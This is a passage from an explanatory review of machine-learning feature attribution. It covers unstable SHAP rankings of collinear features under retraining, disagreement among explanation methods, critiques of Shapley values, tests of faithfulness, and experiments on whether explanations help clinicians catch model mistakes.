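The proof is short because it relies on a strong assumption, that for any pair of collinear features, training can produce models that rank either one higher. The researchers call this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. They argue that it must hold if swapping the two features would leave the prediction problem unchanged and if training is random and treats them alike, because each order then comes up half the time.

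Income and debt-to-income ratio are not perfectly interchangeable. If one predicts default better, its attribution will be larger on average and the order will change less often. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.7, the order stopped changing once the two features' true effects differed by about a fifth. At a correlation of 0.9, the paper's two simulations gave different results. In one, a difference of about a fifth was again enough to keep the order stable, but in the other, 19% of models still reversed it when the difference was more than three times as large.

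The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The theorem needs no assumption beyond the Rashomon property. The 305 verified theorems also include formulas for boosted models and for averaging, which rest on up to 16 axioms. One axiom is that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. Lean confirms that the formulas follow from the axioms, but only experiments can show whether the axioms hold for real models. In the breast cancer models, importance per split typically varied by 35% for trees with a single split and by 66% for trees six levels deep, so the formulas are only approximate.

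### Boosting, lasso and random forests

The theorem applies to any type of model with the Rashomon property, but the type affects how unequal the attributions of two collinear features are. The table gives the theoretical ratio of the larger attribution to the smaller, where ρ is the correlation between the two features.

| Model | How it treats two collinear features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Later trees favour the feature that an early tree chose | 1/(1 − ρ²) |
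| Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that pushes weights to zero | It keeps one and gives the other a weight of zero | Infinite |
| Random forest | Trees train independently, so each feature gets about half the splits | Close to 1 with many trees |

At a correlation of 0.9, the boosting formula gives a ratio of 5.3. The researchers measured split-count ratios of only 2.0 for single-split trees, 1.3 for trees three levels deep and 1.9 for trees six levels deep. They did not test the lasso or forest results on data. The lasso result is also idealised, because a lasso often keeps both features when their correlation is moderate.

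The order can change with retraining even when the ratio is close to 1. If two features are equally useful, a forest might give them attributions of 0.31 and 0.30, with the order due to chance. A reader can tell from those numbers that the order means little, whereas attributions of 0.40 and 0.21 from a boosted model would suggest a real difference.

### How common is instability?

The broadest evidence comes from *The Attribution Impossibility*, which reports a survey of 77 public datasets. The researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each dataset and compared how the models ranked pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a pair unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) had at least one unstable pair. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with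 20 or more.

A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair. That is a low bar, especially for a dataset with hundreds of pairs, and the pair may be far down the ranking. The researchers consider 68% a lower bound because using 20 models would miss about two-thirds of the pairs whose true flip rate is 10%. But they also calculate that a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of appearing unstable, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs could easily count as unstable by mistake.

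They also report that six of nine healthcare datasets were unstable, although two of the nine concern software defects and the biodegradation of chemicals.

The breast cancer dataset shows how bad the problem can be. It describes cell nuclei by measurements such as radius, perimeter and area, which carry almost the same information. In the feature names, "worst" means the average for the three largest nuclei. The researchers trained 50 models and checked four pairs of features whose order published studies had reported as if it were settled.

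| Pair of features | Correlation | Models that contradict the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |

The published rankings may have been faithful to the models behind them, but another team could not expect to reproduce the order of these features. Some of the instability arose because each model had its own training and test records. When the researchers held the records fixed and changed only the seed, the number of unstable pairs in the whole dataset fell from 162 to 102.

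High correlation alone did not make two features swap ranks. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but they swapped in only 2% of models because one is clearly more important than the other.

### What happens with credit data

The credit rankings were more stable than those in the paper's opening example, where income and debt-to-income ratio swap places in about half of the models. In the researchers' simulated credit data, these two features had a correlation of 0.99, yet their order flipped only 8% of the time. In 32,581 real loans from the online lender Lending Club, the researchers found three correlated pairs and no instability. A borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed three times as much.

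In a German credit dataset, two of five models ranked the importance of the applicant's job and whether the applicant had a telephone in the opposite order from the other three. Neither was among the four most important features, so the difference would have affected few readers of the ranking.

Reasons for individual refusals were much less stable. The researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason differed between models. The most common change was between salary and bonus. A lender that reported both as "income" would have given the same reason in either case, so using broader categories can remove some of the instability.

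Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on the credit-card records of 30,000 customers in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally good at separating defaulters from other customers, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. Lin and Wang then ranked the 79 features in each model by total absolute SHAP value.

They measured agreement among the 100 rankings with Kendall's W. This statistic adds up each feature's ranks across all the models and compares the spread of those totals with the spread that identical rankings would give. It is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for random ones. Here it was 0.9775, but this overall figure hides large differences between features:

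| Feature | Position in the ranking | Ranks across 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | Top | First in 96, second in 4 |
| Payment two months late in September | Near the top | Second in 93, first or third in the rest |
| Amount paid in August | Near the top | Fourth to ninth |
| Use of revolving credit in August | Middle | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |
| Payment eight months late in April | Bottom | Last in all 100 |

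The features at the bottom of the ranking are stable because models can learn little from them. For example, only two of the 30,000 customers were eight months late in April. In the middle, many features have similar attributions, so small changes can move them many places. Collinearity probably adds to this, since a customer who used revolving credit in August often did so in July and September too, though Lin and Wang did not test this explanation.

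They conclude that a feature with a high but unstable rank may not be suitable for explaining a refusal. However, their evidence is about global rankings, and a refused applicant needs a local one. In the simulated loan applications, the top reason in the local ranking changed often, which could happen even if the global ranking were stable.

### Changing the type of model

A lender or hospital that rebuilds a model may also change the algorithm. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) compared six models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies will travel by air or by land and sea. They retrained each model 20 times on different splits of the data and compared the five most important features. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of features on both by the number on at least one, so two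 lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67.

The average overlap between the top-feature lists from two retrained versions of the same model was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for a random forest, so most pairs of lists shared at least four features. For a small neural network, it was 0.38, or between two and three shared features. Over all 47 features, a linear model was the most stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.917, because the tree models ordered their many unimportant features almost at random. A correlation over the whole list could therefore mislead an analyst who cares only about the top few features.

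Different types of model agreed less. The average overlap between their top five features was 0.44, and the lowest was 0.11, for a pair that shared only one feature. Yet the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found the same pattern in 24 datasets, including several from healthcare and finance. The study compared local SHAP rankings from four tree-based models and a logistic regression on cases where all five predicted the same outcome. Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

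Some of this difference is unavoidable. A tree can learn that high utilisation is more dangerous for a borrower with late payments, and its attributions will reflect that. A logistic regression without added interaction terms cannot learn this, because it gives each feature a fixed weight. But the comparison may exaggerate the gap. Two models can both predict default when one puts the risk at 51% and the other at 95%, and there is no reason to expect the same explanation for both. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the regression, so some of the gap may come from the method of calculation.

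In another experiment, Thackshanaramana retrained XGBoost with different seeds on the same data and found a correlation of 1.000. The models probably used every row and column for each tree. If so, XGBoost ignored the seed and the experiment compared identical models, so the result doesn't show that retraining is harmless.

### Averaging over retrained models

If chance decides which collinear feature gets the credit, averaging over many models should cancel out the effect of chance. Caraker and colleagues do this with a method called DASH (diversified aggregation of SHAP). It trains 200 XGBoost models with varied settings and gives each tree only 10% to 50% of the features, so that different models have to use different members of a collinear group. It then keeps the models that predict almost as well as the best one, selects up to 30 of them that use the features most differently, and averages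 their SHAP values.

Much of the benefit comes from the averaging alone. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, DASH and a plain average over models with different seeds both scored about 0.98 for stability. On the breast cancer data, DASH scored 0.925 and the plain average about 0.86, compared with 0.376 for the usual single model. A plain average helps only if changing the seed changes the model, since otherwise it averages identical copies.

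A calculation like the one for sampling error gives the number of models needed, with retrained models in place of samples. Suppose the gap between two features' average attributions has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04 across retrained models. If the gaps are normally distributed, a single model has a 31% chance of reversing the features' order.

Averaging M models divides the standard deviation by √M. To bring the chance of a reversal down to 5%, the gap has to be at least 1.645 of these smaller standard deviations, which gives

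M ≥ 1.645² × (SD / gap)² = 2.71 × (0.04 / 0.02)² = 10.8

The analyst therefore needs 11 models.

| Models averaged | Chance that the average reverses the order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 11 | 4.9% |
| 25 | 0.6% |

Halving the gap from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the number of models needed to 44. *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests estimating the gap and the standard deviation from a pilot run of five models, but five are too few for features this close. The estimated gap would have a standard error of 0.018, almost as large as the original gap of 0.02. If the pilot happened to put the gap at 0.04, three models would seem to be enough.

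For worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data, the formula gives about 120 models. The paper reports that the flips had already stopped at 50, but the researchers trained only 50 models, so they probably had only one average of that size and no other to compare it with.

The computation is usually manageable for tabular data. With 500 features and 20 models, the researchers' full set of checks took less than two and a half minutes. The more important drawback is that some features end up tied. If two features are equally useful, their averages converge as the number of models grows, so more retraining won't separate them. The analyst then has to report them as tied, and the ranking is no longer complete. The reader loses only an order that would probably have changed with the next model, but someone still has to test which gaps are small enough to count as ties.

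### Does a flip make the explanation false?

An applicant refused by a model wants to know why that model refused them. If it relied on income, "income" is a true answer, even if a model trained with another seed would have relied on the debt-to-income ratio. *The Attribution Impossibility* accepts that a ranking can be faithful to a single model, and that it is reproducible if the model is fixed. It still calls a refusal notice based on one model a coin flip, and recommends naming income and the debt-to-income ratio jointly as the main risk factors.

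For some models, that advice would produce a false notice. Suppose the lender uses a lasso that kept income and gave the ratio a weight of zero. Averaging importance over retrained models would make both look important, because about half of those models would keep the ratio instead. But the model that scored this applicant did not use the ratio, so a notice that named it would give a false reason.

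The same objection applies to the paper's claim that SHAP audits for discrimination are unreliable when a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, is collinear with a legitimate feature. Retraining may change how heavily a model relies on the postcode, but the auditor needs to know how heavily the model currently used to assess applicants relies on it. The result for one version doesn't carry over to the next, so the lender has to repeat the audit after each retraining.

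If retraining changes the ranking, conclusions drawn from it about patients or borrowers in general are less reliable. A hospital that uses the ranking to decide which measurements to keep collecting could drop a useful one because a collinear measurement happened to rank higher. A lender that compares this year's ranking with last year's could mistake a flip caused by retraining for a change in why people default.

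## Why do explanation methods disagree, and can one be shown to be right?

Explanation methods disagree mainly because they measure different things. One may measure how the output would respond to a small change in a feature, and another how far the feature moved the output from an average. Both can be correct for the same borrower and model. Retraining can also change how features rank, as *The Attribution Impossibility* showed, but the disagreements here arise while the model stays fixed. Nobody can show that one method is right for every purpose, but an analyst with a precise question can often check the answer by running the model.

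### How often do methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about whether the top features were the same, came in the same order, and pushed the prediction in the same direction. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. They did not expect the raw numbers to match, since different methods use different scales.

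Krishna and colleagues developed measures for these concerns. Suppose one method's top three features are late payments, utilisation and income, and another's are late payments, income and age. They share two features out of three, so their feature agreement is 0.67. Only late payments has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 0.33. Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same direction of effect in both lists, and signed rank agreement counts only those that also have the same position. Two further measures compare how the methods order a set of features chosen by the user.

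The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, which use the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. They drew enough samples that more would hardly have changed the explanations, so sampling error was not the main cause of any disagreement. For a neural network trained on the records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features compared with seven in the defendant data, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

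Agreement also depends on the size of the units being ranked. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both ranked the same large patches. Two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and gradient × input only 7% of the time when it was. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition.

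The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. It covers only the 14 people who had faced the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five didn't know what to do. The other two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful.

### One model, two correct answers

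Suppose a lender's risk score adds utilisation to three times late payments, with both features measured as distances from the average borrower. An applicant is 0.2 above average on late payments and 2 above average on utilisation. The gradient ranks late payments first, because its slope is 3 and utilisation's is 1. Multiplying each slope by the applicant's distance from the average gives 0.6 for late payments and 2 for utilisation, which puts utilisation first. The score is more sensitive to late payments, but utilisation is the main reason this applicant's score is above average.

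This difference probably explains why Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between the two methods that report slopes and between the two that report contributions, but strong disagreement across the pairs. The slope methods were the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over nearby points. The contribution methods were gradient × input and integrated gradients, both of which multiply slopes by the distance from a reference.

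Two versions of SHAP can also disagree because they differ in how they fill in the features that the calculation treats as unknown. For example, a model might output x₁ and ignore a second feature, x₂, that has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When both features equal 1, the output is 1. The average output is 0, so the attributions must add up to 1.

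Marginal SHAP fills in an unknown feature with values from the whole population, regardless of the known features. Conditional SHAP uses only values that occur alongside the known ones. If we know only that x₂ is 1, marginal SHAP uses the overall average of x₁, which is 0, while conditional SHAP uses the average of x₁ among cases where x₂ is 1, which is 0.8.

| Known features | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
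|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Shapley's rule averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can enter. In the marginal version, x₁ adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the attributions are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, x₁ adds 1 if it enters first but only 0.2 if it enters second, averaging 0.6. x₂, which the model doesn't use, adds 0.8 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, averaging 0.4. In general, x₂ gets half the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.99 it would get almost as much credit as x₁.

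Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, but their KernelSHAP simplifies the calculation by treating the features as independent, which gives the marginal average instead. A reader therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP" which version a chart shows.

The choice between marginal and conditional values matters most when one of the features is a protected characteristic. Suppose x₂ is age and x₁ is the length of a borrower's credit history. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses age directly needs the marginal value, which is zero because changing the recorded age never changes the output. A lender who cited age in a refusal letter because of the conditional value of 0.4 would misdescribe the model.

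An auditor checking whether the model treats older and younger borrowers differently needs more than the marginal attribution of zero for age. In this example, the average output rises by 0.8 for each standard deviation of age because credit history is correlated with age. The conditional attribution reveals that link, although comparing average scores across age groups would measure it more directly. None of these measures can establish whether the difference is fair. An attribution of zero also doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature, because developers can build a model that uses a feature but whose explanations conceal it.

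Each version also has a technical weakness. Marginal SHAP, like permutation importance, runs the model on unlikely combinations of feature values, so its attributions partly reflect how the model treats people who are unlikely to exist. Conditional SHAP avoids this, but the analyst has to estimate how all the features vary together, which is difficult when there are many. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work showing that conditional SHAP can give large attributions to completely irrelevant features.

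Averaging the two versions would give 0.8 and 0.2, which describe neither what the model uses nor what we can infer about its output from age.

### Why an attribution may not predict the effect of a change

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP cannot guarantee better than random guesses about the effect of changing a feature. Their theorem follows from a similar mismatch. Suppose two models predict default risk from credit utilisation alone. Half of the reference borrowers have drawn 10% of their credit and half have drawn 90%. The applicant has drawn 50%.

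| Utilisation | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 25% |
| 50% (the applicant) | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 25% | 5% |

Both models give the reference borrowers an average risk of 15% and the applicant a risk of 20%, so SHAP gives utilisation an attribution of +5 points in both. But if the risk changes steadily between the rows, drawing a little more credit would raise the applicant's risk in model A and lower it in model B, and nobody could tell from the attribution which model the lender was using.

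The proof generalises this construction. For any behaviour near the case and any value of the attribution, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference average. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect.

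Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of error rates. Suppose an analyst's rule for reading attributions recognises every model with a rising output at least 80% of the time. Then for some models with a falling output, the rule will also answer "rising" about 80% of the time or more. The analyst could do as well by ignoring the attributions and answering "rising" at random 80% of the time.

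This is a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In a family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals, and varied features by up to 10% of their range. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted whether raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output about as well as random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than chance on images. All the models were neural networks, so the experiments don't show how well SHAP would do on a lender's boosted trees.

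Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions directly, by changing the feature and running the model. If the analyst knows how fast the model's output can change as its input changes, a formula gives the number of runs needed. For example, an analyst might want to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output changes no faster than the input, five runs at random values would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would take roughly 20,000.

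### When SHAP credits an irrelevant feature

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) criticise SHAP on logical grounds. They look for sets of features that guarantee the prediction, meaning that it stays the same as long as those features keep their values, whatever happens to the rest. They keep only the sets from which no feature can be dropped without losing this guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one of these minimal sets, and irrelevant otherwise.

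Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small example in which SHAP conflicts with this definition. The model has two features, each either 0 or 1, and these outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both features are 1, the output is 1, and it stays at 1 as long as x₁ does, whatever the value of x₂. So x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

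If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Adding x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and adding it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so the SHAP value of x₁ is 0. Adding x₂ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and adding it second changes nothing, so its SHAP value is 0.25. SHAP therefore assigns all the credit to x₂, even though changing x₂ alone would not have changed this output.

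To see how common such conflicts are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked every possible rule that turns four yes/no features into a yes/no answer, apart from the two that always give the same answer. Of these 65,534 rules, 61.7% had at least one case in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one, and 1.9% had at least one in which an irrelevant feature ranked first. But each rule has 16 cases, and these problems occurred in 10% and 0.16% of all cases, respectively.

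These are not error rates for real models, because many of the rules are too strange for any lender to use and the calculation treats every combination of features as equally likely. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the same misranking can occur with any number of yes/no features, but its conclusion leaves open which kinds of rule are most affected. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds counterexamples to answer the objection that the earlier ones involved only yes/no classifiers.

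Most published replies propose a different calculation instead of defending the existing one. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists several, including one that borrows measures of voting power from political science. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) go further in *Beyond Shapley Values* and question whether the properties used to justify Shapley values are relevant to feature attribution.

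The critics would keep Shapley's averaging but apply it to a different quantity. Létoffé and colleagues replace the expected output with a value that depends on whether the known features guarantee the prediction. In the simplest version, the value is 1 if a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) includes a program, nuSHAP, that estimates the redefined attributions.

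A defender of SHAP could fairly reply that 0.25 correctly answers a different question. The output is 0.25 above average, and outputs are higher on average when x₂ is 1. The example shows that SHAP doesn't measure relevance, which is a serious problem for anyone who reads a zero as proof that a feature played no part in the decision. But relevance is a blunt measure too. If the output is a probability, a feature that can move it from 40% to 40.01% counts as relevant, just like one that can move it to 90%. Létoffé and colleagues let the analyst ignore changes below a chosen size, but then whether a feature counts as relevant depends on the size chosen.

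### Tests of faithfulness can disagree too

When two explanations conflict, an obvious next step is to test which is more faithful to the model. Three common tests work as follows, where s is the model's score for the prediction being explained:

- **Infidelity** measures how badly the attributions predict changes in the score. The analyst alters the inputs, compares the change that the attributions imply with the actual change in s, and averages the squared differences. Lower is better.
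- **Sufficiency** is the drop in s when the analyst keeps only the top-ranked features and removes the rest. Lower is better, because a small drop means that the top features support the prediction by themselves.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop in s when the analyst removes the top-ranked features and keeps the rest. Higher is better, because a large drop means that the prediction depended on them.

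*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Its example has four features, here called A to D, and a score of 20. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, B alone by 3, C alone by 2 and D alone by 1. The table compares three explanations, with the best result on each test in bold.

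| Explanation | Attributions of A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Q | 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| R | 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

P scores best on infidelity because, in this example, the test alters one feature at a time, and P's attributions exactly match the four resulting drops in score. R scores best on comprehensiveness because C and D can substitute for each other, so removing either one lowers the score by at most 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 19. Q scores best on sufficiency because B and C alone give a score of 7, compared with 6 for C and D and 1 for A and B.

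None of the tests is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that they conflict because a list of important features is ambiguous. It could mean that the prediction depends on these features, that they are enough to support it, or that the numbers can be used to predict how the score will change. The analyst has to decide which meaning is intended and justify the choice by how people will use the explanation, as Shanklin and colleagues try to do for US credit refusal notices.

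For example, an engineer who suspects that a model relies on the make of a scanner needs to know what happens when that information is missing, and comprehensiveness comes closest to measuring this. A doctor who will see only three features might care more about whether those three support the prediction, which sufficiency comes closest to measuring. Both tests also require choosing a replacement for each removed feature, which again means choosing between marginal and conditional values.

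### A benchmark with known answers

Researchers can also compare methods on synthetic data, where the correct attributions are known in advance. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared five methods on three synthetic tasks, each with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. One task followed a linear rule, and the other two used curves and combinations of features. Katakam trained neural networks on each task and compared each method's ranking of the features with the correct one. The table gives the average rank correlation.

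| Method | Linear rule | Curved rule | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, filters out patterns in the model's slopes that look like noise, then multiplies the slopes by each feature's distance from the average. It also gave the least credit to useless features on all three tasks. On a third measure, the share of the truly most important features that each method found, LIME scored highest on the linear rule (0.915 against 0.895) and SHAP scored highest on the curved one, by 0.001. The best method depended heavily on the model. LIME was nearly the best for the linear rule, which suits the straight line it fits, and the worst for the other two.

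Katakam derived the "correct" attributions from the rule that generated the data, but an explanation should describe the trained network. On the two harder tasks, the networks fitted the training data perfectly, including random errors in the labels, so they had probably learned to use some of the useless features. A faithful explanation would credit those features and score lower as a result. Katakam also calculated the correct attributions by multiplying slopes by feature values, which is similar to how AGOP-IxG works and may have given that method an advantage.

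When Katakam moved to real data, no method came first on every dataset. For each method, Katakam replaced the top-ranked features with their averages, retrained the network and measured how far its accuracy fell. A larger fall suggests a better ranking. Integrated gradients came first and AGOP-IxG last on census data about incomes, while LIME came first and AGOP-IxG third on records of credit-card defaults. The gap between the best and worst methods was only about 2% on each dataset. This near-tie doesn't mean that the five methods would give a refused borrower similar reasons, because the test uses global rankings and a retrained network can make up for a replaced feature by using a collinear one.

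## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes?

In experiments so far, explanations have not reliably helped clinicians catch a model's mistakes. They often make clinicians more confident and more willing to follow the model's advice, which helps when the advice is right but does harm when it is wrong. The evidence is thin, however, because a typical study involves about ten clinicians and few researchers have tested what happens when the model is wrong.

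### Trust, reliance and correct decisions

Researchers measure trust, reliance and correctness, and a good result on one is not evidence of a good result on the others. Trust is the clinician's belief that the model will help. Reliance is how much the clinician acts on the model's advice, usually measured by how far their decision moves towards it. Correctness is whether the final decision is right for the patient.

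*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) links the last two in a measure called appropriate reliance. Clinicians rely on a model appropriately if they use its estimate when it is better than their own and disregard it when it is worse.

Clinicians who use a model can become more accurate on average without catching any of its mistakes. Suppose a model is correct for 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor working alone would be correct for 80. A doctor who accepted every recommendation would be correct for 10 more patients, but would also accept all 10 of the model's mistakes. To find out whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes, researchers have to show them wrong predictions, some with explanations and some without.

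### A biased model and chest X-rays

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

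Jabbour and colleagues first showed every participant two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. They randomly chose 226 of the participants to see explanations as well.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
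| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard model helped it, and explanations undid little of the harm. The difference between the last two rows (2.3 points before rounding) was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations could have undone almost two-thirds of the harm or made it slightly worse.

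These were image explanations, so the result may not apply to SHAP charts. A SHAP chart of a patient's record names each feature, but a highlighted patch of an X-ray doesn't name what the model found there. A doctor might find it easier to object to "age" than to a coloured area near the collarbone. The participants also judged written cases in a survey, where they couldn't examine a patient or ask a colleague.

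### SHAP and orders for blood

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested SHAP with 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before surgery. They made each decision twice, before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice was a result alone, a result with a SHAP chart, or a result with a SHAP chart and a written clinical interpretation, with six cases for each format.

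The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is the change in the clinician's answer divided by the change needed to match the system:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (system's answer − first answer)

Suppose a doctor plans to order four units of blood and the system recommends two. If the doctor then orders three, the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the doctor still orders four and 1 if the doctor orders two.

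| Clinicians | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (training in a subspecialty) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (training in a specialty) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The senior doctors changed most, moving about a third of the way towards the system's answer with a bare result and almost three-quarters of the way with the full explanation. The differences were not significant among fellows or among clinicians in surgical departments, whose average weights were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58. Trust and satisfaction also rose with each addition.

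None of this shows that the decisions improved, because weight of advice measures how far doctors moved toward the advice, whether it was good or bad. If the patient in the example needed four units, the doctor who moved from four to two would still get a perfect score of 1, even though the patient would receive too little blood. The study compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether the decisions were correct. The written interpretation may also have persuaded doctors by adding a medical argument for the result, whether or not the model had used that reasoning.

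In a thesis by Orlowska, clinicians judged predictions about whether COVID-19 patients should go home or stay in hospital, explained with SHAP, a decision tree or a readable model. They followed 86% of the predictions, although only half were correct. Even if they followed all 50 correct predictions in every 100, they must also have followed 36 of the 50 wrong ones, so they followed at least 72% of the wrong predictions. Orlowska compared three kinds of explanation, so this figure doesn't show how many wrong predictions the clinicians would have followed without any explanation.

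### A faulty explanation of ordinary advice

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wrong explanations. The model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 past cases, first alone, then with the model's dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

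| What clinicians saw | Average error (units of insulin) | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's record only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Record and recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Record, recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation did not significantly change accuracy. The improvement over working alone was significant, but only the less experienced clinicians clearly benefited. Everyone judged the same cases under each condition, with the conditions in the same order and at least a week apart, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

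For ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones by shuffling the features and their contributions. Experts checked that none of the new pairs made medical sense. The explanations then helped less and in some cases made performance worse, especially for the junior clinicians.

Unlike in the X-ray experiment, where the predictions were biased, the dose here still came from the ordinary model, and a nonsensical explanation was enough to undermine the benefit of the recommendation. Some of the loss may have been reasonable, because the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, and clinicians should become less confident when they see a nonsensical explanation. Even so, the result makes unstable rankings a clinical concern, because a misleading explanation can accompany a good prediction.

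### Why averages hide differences between clinicians

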